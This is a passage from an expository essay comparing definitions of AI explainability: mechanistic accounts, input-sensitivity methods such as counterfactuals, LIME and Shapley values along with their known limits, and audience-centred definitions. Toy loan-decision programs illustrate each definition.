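- any research by members of a particular community, which grew up around AI safety
- any research on interpreting AI, especially language models

Only the first use comes close to the mechanism definition. A researcher who notices that a neuron is active whenever a text mentions Paris has described the network's internals but has not shown that the neuron affects the output. Under the community use, the label describes only who wrote a paper.

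Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. When researchers extended this work from images to language, they encountered an older community of language researchers already studying networks' internals. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that confusion over the word "mechanistic" reflects the divide between these groups.

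Some researchers want a stricter definition, under which a mechanistic explanation must trace the complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most early work in the field. Even the account of induction heads would not qualify until someone had also explained how the model detects that a sequence is repeating.

### The argument for the definition

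Supporters of the mechanism definition can defend it with a short argument:

1. An explanation of an event cites its causes.
2. The causes of a model's output lie in the computation.
3. So an account that omits the computation does not explain the output.

The first premise has some support from psychology. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite experiments in which people preferred explanations that gave the causal mechanism behind an event. But people can prefer one kind of explanation without rejecting the others, and some explanations cite no causes. For example, 23 coins can't be shared equally among three people because 23 is not divisible by three. A supporter of the premise can answer that a model's output is an event in a machine, so asking why it occurred means asking what caused it. This narrower premise is plausible, but it leaves out people who ask for an explanation when they want a justification,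 such as a rejected applicant who wants to know whether the decision was fair.

The second premise is weaker, because inputs are causes too. If removing a late payment would have reversed the refusal, the late payment helped cause the refusal. That payment is a fact about the applicant, not a step in the program. The lender's choice of rule is another cause outside the computation.

A late payment can be a cause of the lender's decision even if, as a supporter might reply, it affects the decision only through the program's steps. An investigator can likewise explain a barn fire by naming the dropped match, without describing the chemistry of burning wood. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves observe that a complete account of any complex chain of causes would be burdensome, and that people leave most of it out. If a good explanation can omit some causes, we need a further reason why it can't omit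 the computation. The demand for intermediate steps also has no obvious stopping point, since beneath the lender's code are the processor's instructions, and beneath those are voltages in a chip.

So the argument supports the claim that someone who knows only which inputs mattered does not know how the model got from them to its output, but it does not establish its stronger conclusion. Whether that person has missed anything important depends on what they want to use the explanation for.

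### Two loan programs with the same record

Suppose two lenders use different programs. Program A refuses a loan if L and D are both at least 1. Program B refuses if L + D exceeds 1.5. The programs always agree as long as both inputs can only be 0 or 1. Then both lenders start recording the number of late payments, so L can be 2.

| Late payments (L) | High debt (D) | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
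| 0 | 0 | Grant | Grant |
| 1 | 0 | Grant | Grant |
| 0 | 1 | Grant | Grant |
| 1 | 1 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2 | 0 | Grant | Refuse |
| 2 | 1 | Refuse | Refuse |

Program A gives a loan to an applicant with two late payments and no debt, because D is 0. Program B refuses the same applicant, because 2 + 0 = 2, which is more than 1.5. In the last row, both programs refuse an applicant with two late payments and high debt, but paying off the debt would reverse only A's decision. An adviser who had studied only the first four rows would tell both lenders' customers to pay down their debts, and would be wrong about B.

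Someone who had read the programs could have predicted all this before the first such applicant arrived. A supporter of the sensitivity definition can reply that testers aren't limited to inputs they have already seen, so anyone who can run the programs can set L to 2 and find the difference. That is a good answer when there are two inputs, but when there are hundreds, a tester cannot try every combination and may not guess which untried ones matter. Someone who knows the steps can often work that out. Barez and colleagues make the related point about AI safety that tests of behaviour can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

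The mechanism may matter even when two programs agree on every possible input. If L and D can only be 0 or 1, applicants have no reason to care which program the lender uses, but an engineer who has to change the program does. The engineer could make B refuse anyone with either problem by lowering its threshold from 1.5 to 0.5, whereas A has no such threshold.

This advantage depends on having the right account of the steps. With a large network, researchers have to infer that account from experiments on a limited set of prompts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists common errors in the field, including the assumption that a mechanism will hold beyond the prompts used to test it. Someone who studied a network only on the first four rows of the table might conclude that it checks L and D separately when it adds them.

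### When several mechanisms fit the same network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual tests single out one mechanism. They trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be broken into smaller logical steps in many ways. A network might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it might check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and output 1 if either check succeeds.

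The researchers tried two common strategies. In the first, they ran parts of the network on their own and kept all 85 circuits that performed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logical steps that agreed with the neurons' activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested the matches with interventions, accepting a match only if changing the neurons' states changed the network's output exactly as changing the corresponding step would change the algorithm's. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

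The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. Under the first strategy, no network had only one account. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of accounts, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further.

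Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, so they examined only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits. If the earlier layers contain any working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

Many of the 85 circuits might fail a test of necessity, because running a circuit alone shows that it could do the job, not that the full network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard of this kind, under which an explanation must account for the whole network and justify leaving any part out. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough, since a rival with one more neuron is not obviously wrong. The objection about running circuits alone does not apply to the 159 matches, which came from interventions on the full network. These matches are a more serious problem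 for the mechanism definition than the 85 circuits, because interventions are the field's best evidence.

Another reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter, because engineers can use any account that lets them predict and control a model, even if other accounts would work as well. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and compare it to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that success on a test task justifies a broader claim only if it rules out rival accounts that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. Programs A and B are such rivals, since they pass the same four tests but treat a new applicant differently. The pragmatic reply also gives up much of what distinguished the mechanism definition, because if any account that predicts outputs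 will do, it no longer matters whether the model really works that way.

Results from networks with a handful of neurons may not apply to language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at larger scales, but think anyone who believes this should show why. Their results give some reason to doubt it, since larger networks had more competing accounts. But a language model uses shared parts to perform a vast number of tasks, and training on more tasks reduced the number of accounts in the experiments.

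### Choosing a level of description

Researchers agree on the arithmetic a network performs, because anyone with its parameters can list every multiplication and addition, and there is only one such list. They give competing accounts when they try to summarise the list as an algorithm that a person can follow.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation of a circuit as a simpler causal model whose output stays within a chosen error of the circuit's output on a given task. Under this definition, a circuit is a perfectly accurate interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. Interpretations cannot be unique, because choosing a different level of detail gives a different interpretation.

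Some of these explanations are compatible. "The program refuses people who have both problems" and "it reads L and, if L is 1, reads D" can both be true of one program, because they describe it at different levels of detail. "It adds L and D" and "it checks them separately" are rival explanations at the same level. Méloux and colleagues held the level fixed and still found many rivals, so differences in level cannot account for their results.

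A description that is true at one level can suggest something false about a more detailed level. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds the numbers when it computes 36 + 59. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features estimate the size of the answer while others supply the last digit, much as a person might remember that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. Someone who assumed that the model adds column by column and carries the one, as children learn to do, would be wrong about the mechanism even though that method gives the same answers.

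Many researchers use a theory called causal abstraction to decide whether a simple description is faithful to a complicated network. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it, researchers divide the network's variables into groups and match each group to a variable in the simple description. They then check that interventions have matching effects in both. In the Dallas example, the simple description has a variable for the state. Changing it from Texas to California should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento, and changing the corresponding features in the network had that effect.

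The same paper notes that researchers want circuits that are faithful, complete and small, but often cannot have all three. In Ameisen and colleagues' work, for example, a graph for one prompt had 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87. Smaller versions were easier to read but less complete, scoring 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27.

A claim to understand a mechanism is therefore hard to assess unless it comes with a level of description, a range of inputs and an acceptable error. For prompts like the Dallas one, it is reasonable to say that the model looks up the state and then its capital, as long as the description is at the level of whole concepts and the shortcut is listed as a known exception. Saying that the model answers geography questions in general this way would go well beyond the evidence.

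How much detail is enough also depends on who is meant to understand the model. Afroogh and colleagues set a stricter standard than most. They count a model as interpretable only if its variables and steps also fit the scientific knowledge of the field where people use it. Rudin's rule list might fail that test because, although anyone can follow it, it contains no theory of why people commit crimes. Large networks may be a harder case, since Barez and colleagues point out that a network may compute with concepts for which people have no words. An accurate description of its steps might then be impossible to follow, and any version that people could follow would have to leave out some of those concepts.

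## Explainability as showing how outputs change with inputs

People may never be able to follow the steps of a network that computes with concepts they have no words for. They can still change an input, run the network again and see what happens to the output, and the sensitivity definition requires only this.

Most common explanation tools try to show how a model's outputs change with its inputs. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 24 had used feature attribution, and between them they reported 16 different techniques. These techniques often explain the same model output differently, so we need to ask whether the problem is this definition of explainability or only the tools.

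### Answering "what if" questions

The philosopher James Woodward defends a general version of this idea in *Making Things Happen* (2003). In his view, an explanation shows how an event depends on its causes, so that people who have it can say what would have happened if things had been different. A drop in air pressure helps to explain a storm, because the storm would not have happened without it. A falling barometer doesn't explain the storm, since holding the needle up would not have prevented it.

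This view suits AI models well because people can test claims about how an output would change. A lender can change one entry in an application and run the model again, whereas nobody can rerun last week's weather at a different pressure.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining an automated decision by stating how the inputs would have had to differ to change the outcome. In their example, a lender tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. This assumes that everything else about her stays the same. They stress that the explanation describes the decision-maker and need not match how the world works. If someone trusts a colleague only because she is a Capricorn, her star sign explains the trust, although it has nothing to do with her honesty.

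Woodward's account doesn't settle the dispute between the sensitivity and mechanism definitions, because people can ask "what if" questions about internal steps too. Researchers asked one when they replaced Texas features with California features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Supporters of the sensitivity definition must therefore also claim that questions about inputs are enough. They usually are for a loan applicant, because she can change her debts but not the lender's code.

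### Measuring sensitivity

The simplest measure is the gradient, which lists a slope, ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ, for each input *j*. The slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In Sokol's short sum, the slopes are the multipliers, so raising *x*₇ by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.09. In a nonlinear model, the slope at one point may be very different from the slope nearby. The gradient doesn't help explain a program that only grants or refuses applications, because a tiny change in an applicant's debt almost never alters the decision. Günther, Szabados and colleagues point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) that decision trees have the same problem, since their slope is zero almost everywhere.

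Counterfactual explanations deal with larger changes. The nearest counterfactual is the solution to this problem, where *x* is the original input, *c* is the decision and ‖*v*‖ is the size of the change *v*:

minimise ‖*v*‖ subject to *c*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *c*(*x*)

To find counterfactuals in practice, Wachter and colleagues search for a new input *x*′ that minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

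The first term penalises missing the desired output *y*′, and the second penalises moving far from the original input. They increase the weight λ until the output is close enough to *y*′.

Someone also has to choose how to measure the size of a change. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (the typical distance between people's values and the middle value) and adding up the results. Suppose an applicant could win a loan by earning £15,000 more or by owing £4,000 less. If the typical deviation is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debt, the distances are 1.5 and 2, so the extra income is the smaller change, even though it is larger in pounds. They chose this measure partly because it favours changing only a few inputs, which makes the explanation easier to understand.

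LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model near one input. The tool generates inputs *x*′ close to the original, runs the black box on each of them, and looks for a weighted sum of the inputs that gives similar outputs. In one common version, it chooses the list of weights β that minimises

average of (β·*x*′ − *f*(*x*′))² + λ‖β‖²

The first term measures the gap between the simple model's outputs and the black box's, and the second keeps the weights small. The user then reads each weight as the importance of its input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting the simple model introduces several sources of uncertainty, so the weights can be less certain than they look.

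Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs and the payoff is the output. The calculation starts from a baseline, which is an input chosen for comparison. It switches the baseline's values to the applicant's values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each switch. An input's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order of switching. For a model with *d* inputs, the formula is

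φⱼ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *j*.

According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), once *v* and the baseline are fixed, Shapley values are the only scores that meet three conditions mathematicians have proposed for a fair division. One condition is that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Exact values require a calculation over all 2ᵈ groups of inputs, so tools such as SHAP usually estimate them from samples.

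### Both problems or either

An applicant can draw different conclusions from a Shapley value and a counterfactual, even when both are correct. Suppose one lender refuses applicants who have both a late payment (L) and high debt (D), as in the original loan program, and another refuses applicants who have either. A refusal is scored as 1 and a loan as 0. The applicant has both problems, and the baseline is someone with neither.

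| Order of adding the problems | Lender that refuses for both | Lender that refuses for either |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment, then debt | L adds 0, D adds 1 | L adds 1, D adds 0 |
| Debt, then late payment | D adds 0, L adds 1 | D adds 1, L adds 0 |
| Average | L 0.5, D 0.5 | L 0.5, D 0.5 |

The Shapley values are the same for both lenders, but if the applicant pays off her debt, the first lender will give her the loan and the second will still refuse. Her nearest counterfactual reflects this difference, since it is one change away at the first lender and two at the second.

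Shapley values divide responsibility for the whole difference between an applicant with no problems and an applicant with two, and an even split is reasonable at both lenders. But the applicant didn't ask how to divide responsibility. If a lender sends her the two scores as an explanation, she may well conclude that fixing one problem gets her halfway to a loan, which is wrong at either lender.

The result of a LIME-style fit depends on which neighbours the tool uses. If it gives equal weight to all four possible applicants and includes a constant term in the weighted sum, each problem gets a weight of 0.5 at both lenders. If it uses only the applicant herself and the two people who each differ from her in one respect, the weights are 1 and 1 at the first lender and 0 and 0 at the second. The narrower fit correctly shows that no single change will help at the second lender, but it does not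 show that making both changes would.

*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) combines the two approaches by dividing credit among features for the change in output between a person's actual input and a counterfactual one. It breaks the move between the two inputs into small steps on a grid, so that it can share out the part of the change that features produce only in combination. This could help someone understand a counterfactual that a tool has already found, but it would not show whether there was an easier one.

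### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The problem with the two lenders also occurs in larger programs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of attribution methods, those that are both complete and linear, can fail to reveal how a model behaves near a given input.

A method is complete if its scores always add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline:

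Σ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − average of *f* over the baseline

Some models add up separate functions, one for each input. A method is linear if it always scores each input of such a model as if that input's function were the whole model. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. In Sokol's sum, with zeros as the baseline, both methods give scores of 0.1, 0.7, −0.1 and −0.3. These add up to 0.4, which is the output of 0.6 minus the baseline output of 0.2.

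Suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's approval score. She sees only the attribution and answers "raise" or "lower". Her true-positive rate is her chance of answering "raise" when that is correct, and her true-negative rate is her chance of answering "lower" when that is correct. Both rates refer to the model on which she does worst. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method,

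true-positive rate + true-negative rate ≤ 1

She could do as well by tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 + 0.5, or by always answering "raise", which gives 1 + 0.

The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant but receive the same attribution. For example, income might be the models' only input, with an applicant who earns £40,000 and a baseline of £60,000. Both models give the applicant an approval score of 0.5 and the baseline 0.7, so a complete method must attribute −0.2 to income in both. In one model the approval score rises steadily with income, reaching 0.52 at £42,000. In the other it dips to 0.48 at £42,000 before climbing to 0.7. The −0.2 alone is therefore not enough to tell the two models apart.

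The general argument works the same way. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution score, we can adjust the model further from the applicant, where some of the baseline lies, until the difference between the output and the baseline average equals that score. Linearity extends this to models with many inputs, because a model can be a sum in which only one input matters.

The theorem assumes a "moderately rich" class of models, meaning one that includes functions made of a few straight pieces joined together. Ordinary neural networks qualify, but linear models, on which the methods work correctly, do not. The theorem also assumes that inputs can take many values, so the two lenders with yes-or-no inputs illustrate the problem but are not an instance of the theorem.

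Users can misread even a score of zero, because changing an input whose Shapley value is 0 can still change the output. For example, a network that computes XOR outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ. At (1,1), with (0,0) as the baseline, each input adds 1 if it is switched first and subtracts 1 if it is switched second, so its average contribution, the Shapley value, is 0. Yet changing either input alone would change the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this inference isn't safe in general.

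The theorem concerns the worst case, so it may not describe networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They moved one input up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether attributions could predict which direction would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. Poor performance is therefore not limited to the worst case, although the tests covered only small networks and small changes.

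Repeated direct queries did better in theory. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, any input value that noticeably moves the output has neighbours that move it too, so a tester who tries enough random values is likely to hit one. In an example with ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs of the model would detect a dependence more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms.

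So the theorem shows that one way of summarising sensitivity fails, but it doesn't refute the definition. The tester who runs the model 20,000 times still meets the definition by showing how the model's outputs change with its inputs. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together, and a picture may have thousands of pixels, so nobody could show how the output responds to every change. A claim that a model is explainable in this sense is therefore hard to assess unless it specifies which inputs may change, and by how much.

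### When explanation methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Hardly any minded that the methods gave inputs different scores, since 24 thought the scores were not comparable across methods. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the result. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

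Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five that share three inputs score 0.6. They compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and several kinds of gradient, on tables, news articles and photographs. On a network trained to predict COMPAS risk labels from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same positions. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

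Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that methods disagree largely because they compute different quantities, so it usually makes no sense to ask which one is correct. In Sokol's sum, for example, the most important input is *x*₇ by slope (−0.9) but *x*₄ by contribution to this particular output (0.7), and both rankings are correct. Krishna and colleagues' results fit this account. Plain gradients agreed with a smoothed version of themselves, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each slope by the input's value, but the two groups disagreed with each other.

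However, this reply only helps people who know which quantity they want. Krishna and colleagues ran a separate online study in which 25 people, about half of them academics, compared pairs of conflicting explanations. Participants who chose between them often cited the method's theory or publication date, or said that one explanation matched their intuition. Intuition can mislead them, because a model may be doing something that nobody expected. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts at work, seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two tried to measure which explanation was more faithful.

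Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers report the assumptions behind every attribution, and offer a ten-item checklist for doing so. *GRANITE* (2026) instead looks for groups of inputs on which different methods agree. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns, however, that methods can agree and all be wrong. For the lender that refuses for either problem, Shapley values and a broad LIME fit both assign 0.5 to each problem, which could persuade an applicant to fix only one.

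Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8 per cent of the pairs, the models' three most important inputs were not the same, and 8 per cent of pairs had none of the three in common. An auditor might find a person's sex among the top inputs of one model and not the other. This is consistent with the sensitivity definition, since models that agree about one loan applicant can still respond differently to changes in her application. The advice she receives may therefore depend on which of several equally good models the lender happened to pick.

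### Choosing a baseline

Shapley values depend on the baseline, and there is often no obvious one. For the lender that refuses only applicants with both problems, the baseline could be someone with a late payment but low debt. The applicant differs from that person only in her debt, so debt gets a score of 1 and the late payment gets 0. If the baseline is instead someone with high debt and no late payment, the scores swap. The other lender, which refuses applicants with either problem, would also refuse both of these people, so both scores are 0 with either baseline.

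A baseline can reflect the question someone is asking, even if the choice looks arbitrary. An applicant who asks why the lender refused her and accepted her neighbour is using her neighbour as the baseline, and "because of your debt" may be the correct answer. Problems arise when a tool sets the baseline and nobody tells the applicant. Programmers often use zero for every input, which may not match any real applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with each input's minimum value, and that users had no way of knowing in advance which baseline suited their task.

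Another reply is to average over many baselines, as SHAP usually does. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, each problem scores 0.375 at the lender that refuses only applicants with both problems and 0.125 at the lender that refuses applicants with either. The average does distinguish the lenders, but an applicant couldn't tell from either number how many problems she has to fix. The averages also vary with the sample of people used, so repeated runs of SHAP can give different explanations of the same decision by the same model, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes. A larger sample reduces this variation but doesn't determine who should be in the sample.

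### Correlated and unrealistic inputs

Inputs are often correlated. For example, people with late payments tend to have high debts. Suppose a program refuses anyone with a late payment and never reads the debt. Half of all applicants have both a late payment and high debt, and the rest have neither. The two common ways to compute *v*(*S*) when an input is missing give different answers here.

The marginal method fills in the missing input with values from randomly chosen applicants, regardless of the known inputs. It gives an applicant with both problems a score of 0.5 for the late payment and 0 for the debt. The conditional method uses values only from applicants who match on the known inputs. Anyone with high debt also has a late payment, so knowing about the debt is enough to predict a refusal. The conditional method therefore gives each problem a score of 0.25, even though the program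 never reads the debt.

Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods' values agree only when inputs are independent. The conditional method suits someone who wants to know what a person's debt reveals about her chances. The marginal method better fits the sensitivity definition, which concerns what happens when somebody changes an input.

But the marginal method has to run the program on combinations that never occur, such as a late payment with low debt. Günther and colleagues prove that this can make SHAP useless for learning about real cases. In the loan example, suppose every real applicant has both problems or neither. A program that reads only the late payment and a program that requires both problems then give the same result for each applicant. But their Shapley values differ because the programs give different results for the combinations that never occur. With a baseline of no problems,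 an applicant with both gets values of 1 for the late payment and 0 for the debt under the first program, and 0.5 for each under the second.

Unrealistic inputs can still be worth testing, because an auditor may want to know what a program would do with a kind of applicant it has not yet processed, such as the applicants with two late payments in the previous section. But the results should not be presented to a customer as facts about applicants like her.

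Correlated inputs also make importance rankings unstable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof about rankings of inputs for a whole model, rather than for one decision. No such ranking can be faithful to each model, stable when engineers retrain the model, and complete, meaning that it places every input above or below every other. When income and debt ratio carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another an equally good model that relies more on debt ratio. A faithful and complete ranking must place income higher for the first model and debt ratio higher for the second, so it can't be stable.

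In their example, when a credit model is retrained 20 times on the same data, income could rank first about half the time and debt ratio the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the scores over 25 or more retrained models and reporting a tie where inputs are interchangeable. This suits someone who wants to know which facts about borrowers matter in general. But only one of those models is used to assess an applicant, and if that model relies on income, the tie misleads her about her case.

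Counterfactuals can also contain unrealistic inputs. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year results from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, and asked what would have to change for each student to get an average result. The dataset codes race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they allowed only 0 and 1, it proposed an earlier grade average of −1.6 for a student who had 3.7. This happened because the distance measure treated a change of one grade point as equal to a change of one exam mark. After they adjusted for the spread of each input, the counterfactual for the same student lowered the grade average from 3.7 to 3.5 and the exam score from 48 to 33.1.

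With race limited to 0 and 1, the counterfactual for each black student in the examples included a change of race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

Counterfactuals are harder to use for images. A change to a photograph that is barely visible to a person can make a network label it as something else. Formally, this is an excellent counterfactual because the change is so small, but it gives people almost no information they can use. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual must describe a world that is possible as well as close to the actual one, and that researchers don't yet know how to guarantee this for images. For loans, they suggest giving people several counterfactuals, because the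 smallest change may be one that the applicant can't make.

### How much one explanation reveals

Günther and colleagues ask what a person can infer about a model's other decisions from an explanation of one decision. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone does not rule out. What the person can infer depends on what she already knows about the model. If she knows that it is linear, one output and its gradient determine the whole model. If the model might also have tiny wiggles, the slope at a single point could be almost anything, so she can infer nothing from it about other cases.

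They prove similar results for other methods. SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about trees whose depth has a known limit. For trees of unlimited depth, no finite number of explanations is enough to help. This agrees with Bilodeau and colleagues' result on direct queries, which also relied on a limit to how fast the output could change.

An applicant learns more from the nearest counterfactual than from an arbitrary one. If she knows that the smallest change that would win her the loan has a distance of 2, she also knows that every smaller change would fail, however complicated the model is. An arbitrary counterfactual doesn't rule out smaller changes, and people usually receive this kind because most tools use search shortcuts that can't ensure the result is the nearest.

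This standard is demanding because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty, and engineers may reasonably assume that a trained model's outputs don't fluctuate erratically between similar inputs. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data and finding bugs. They are more worried about people who act on an explanation, such as an applicant who hears that owing £4,000 less would have won her the loan, pays off £5,000 to be safe, and is refused again because the model behaves differently at that amount. They suggest also telling people how simple or stable the model is. A lender with a more stable model could tell an applicant that any reduction between £4,000 and £10,000 would be enough, but it could only be sure by testing the whole range or knowing something about how the model works inside.

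## Explainability as understanding by a particular audience

A lender that has tested every level of debt can tell an applicant in one sentence how much she must pay off to get the loan. A spreadsheet of the test results would give her the same information, but she may learn nothing from it. The sensitivity definition gives no reason to prefer the sentence to the spreadsheet, but under the audience definition only the sentence explains the decision to her.

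### An exact definition

Bohlender and Köhl put this idea into exact terms, defining explanations before they define explainable systems:

- *E* explains *X* to a group *G* if and only if *E* represents some information and any representative member of *G* who processes *E* thereby comes to understand *X*.
- A system *S* is explainable by means *M*, with respect to *X* and *G*, if and only if *M* can produce an *E* that explains *X* to *G*.

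Here *X* is the explanandum, the thing to be explained, and *M* is whatever produces the explanation. *M* can be a person, another program or *S* itself, in which case the system is called self-explainable. For example, if engineers write a good manual for a navigation system, drivers can understand what the system can do even if the system explains nothing itself.

A representative member has the knowledge and abilities typical of the group, so a map symbol can explain a detour to drivers in general even if one driver can't read maps. But the result can depend on which group is chosen. A lender's letter in English may explain a refusal to "applicants who read English" but not to "applicants". The definition also requires a single *E* that works for the whole group, so a lender with a log for its engineers and a letter for its customers may have nothing that explains the decision to both.

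The definition requires only that *M* can produce an explanation, not that anyone receives one. A lender could meet this requirement without sending an applicant an explanation, which wouldn't help the applicant. Bohlender and Köhl noticed this and left it for later work.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020) reached a similar definition. They started from a dictionary definition of an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make something clear, and observed that which details are suitable, and whether they make the matter clear, depends on the audience. They therefore began their definition with "given an audience", and called an AI explainable if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand.

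This definition is narrower than Bohlender and Köhl's. The AI itself has to produce the explanation, so a manual would not count. The explanation also has to be about how the AI works, which is closer to the mechanism definition, but an applicant who wants to know what she could change may not care how it works.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also leave out the audience when they discuss measurement. They think it is hard to measure understanding objectively, but possible to measure how far a model's internals can be explained, for example by counting how many parameters a simplification removes. But a developer could halve the number of parameters in a network without helping any reader understand it. They are more consistent about linear models, which they consider transparent in all of Lipton's senses, though they say non-experts may still need charts or other aids.

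### One loan program, three audiences

In the original loan example, the program refuses an applicant with both a late payment (L) and high debt (D). Three people might each want to understand something about that refusal.

| | Engineer | Loan officer | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they want to understand | Which checks led to the refusal | Whether the refusal could rest on a mistake in the records | What she could change to get the loan |
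| Means | The program's own log | A manual and the applicant's file | A letter from the branch |
| Explanation | "L = 1, D = 1, refuse" | The rule, and where each of the two entries came from | "Either problem alone would have been acceptable, and you can pay down the debt" |

The program is self-explainable only to the engineer, because the applicant and the loan officer rely on documents that people wrote. The explanations are not interchangeable. Most applicants would not understand the log, and the engineer could not learn from the letter whether the program checks L and D separately or adds them. The letter also would not help the loan officer discover that the late payment belongs to another customer with the same name.

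### Technical skill, knowledge of the field, and purpose

The engineer can read code, the loan officer knows about credit, and each of the three people wants an explanation for a different purpose. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, treat technical knowledge, knowledge of the field and the purpose of the explanation as things that can vary independently.

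Two loan officers may have the same task and know the same amount about credit, but only the one who can program will be able to use the log. A radiologist and a family doctor may know equally little about machine learning and both want to check the same X-ray diagnosis. Gilpin and colleagues suggest that the radiologist's explanation should focus on visual features of the image, and the family doctor's on what those features mean.

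The purpose of an explanation can vary even for one person. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) sorts the people with an interest in a system into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators, and notes that one person can belong to several of these classes. A loan officer who applies for a loan at her own bank has the same knowledge in both roles, but as an officer she wants to know whether the records are right, and as an applicant she wants to know how to get the loan.

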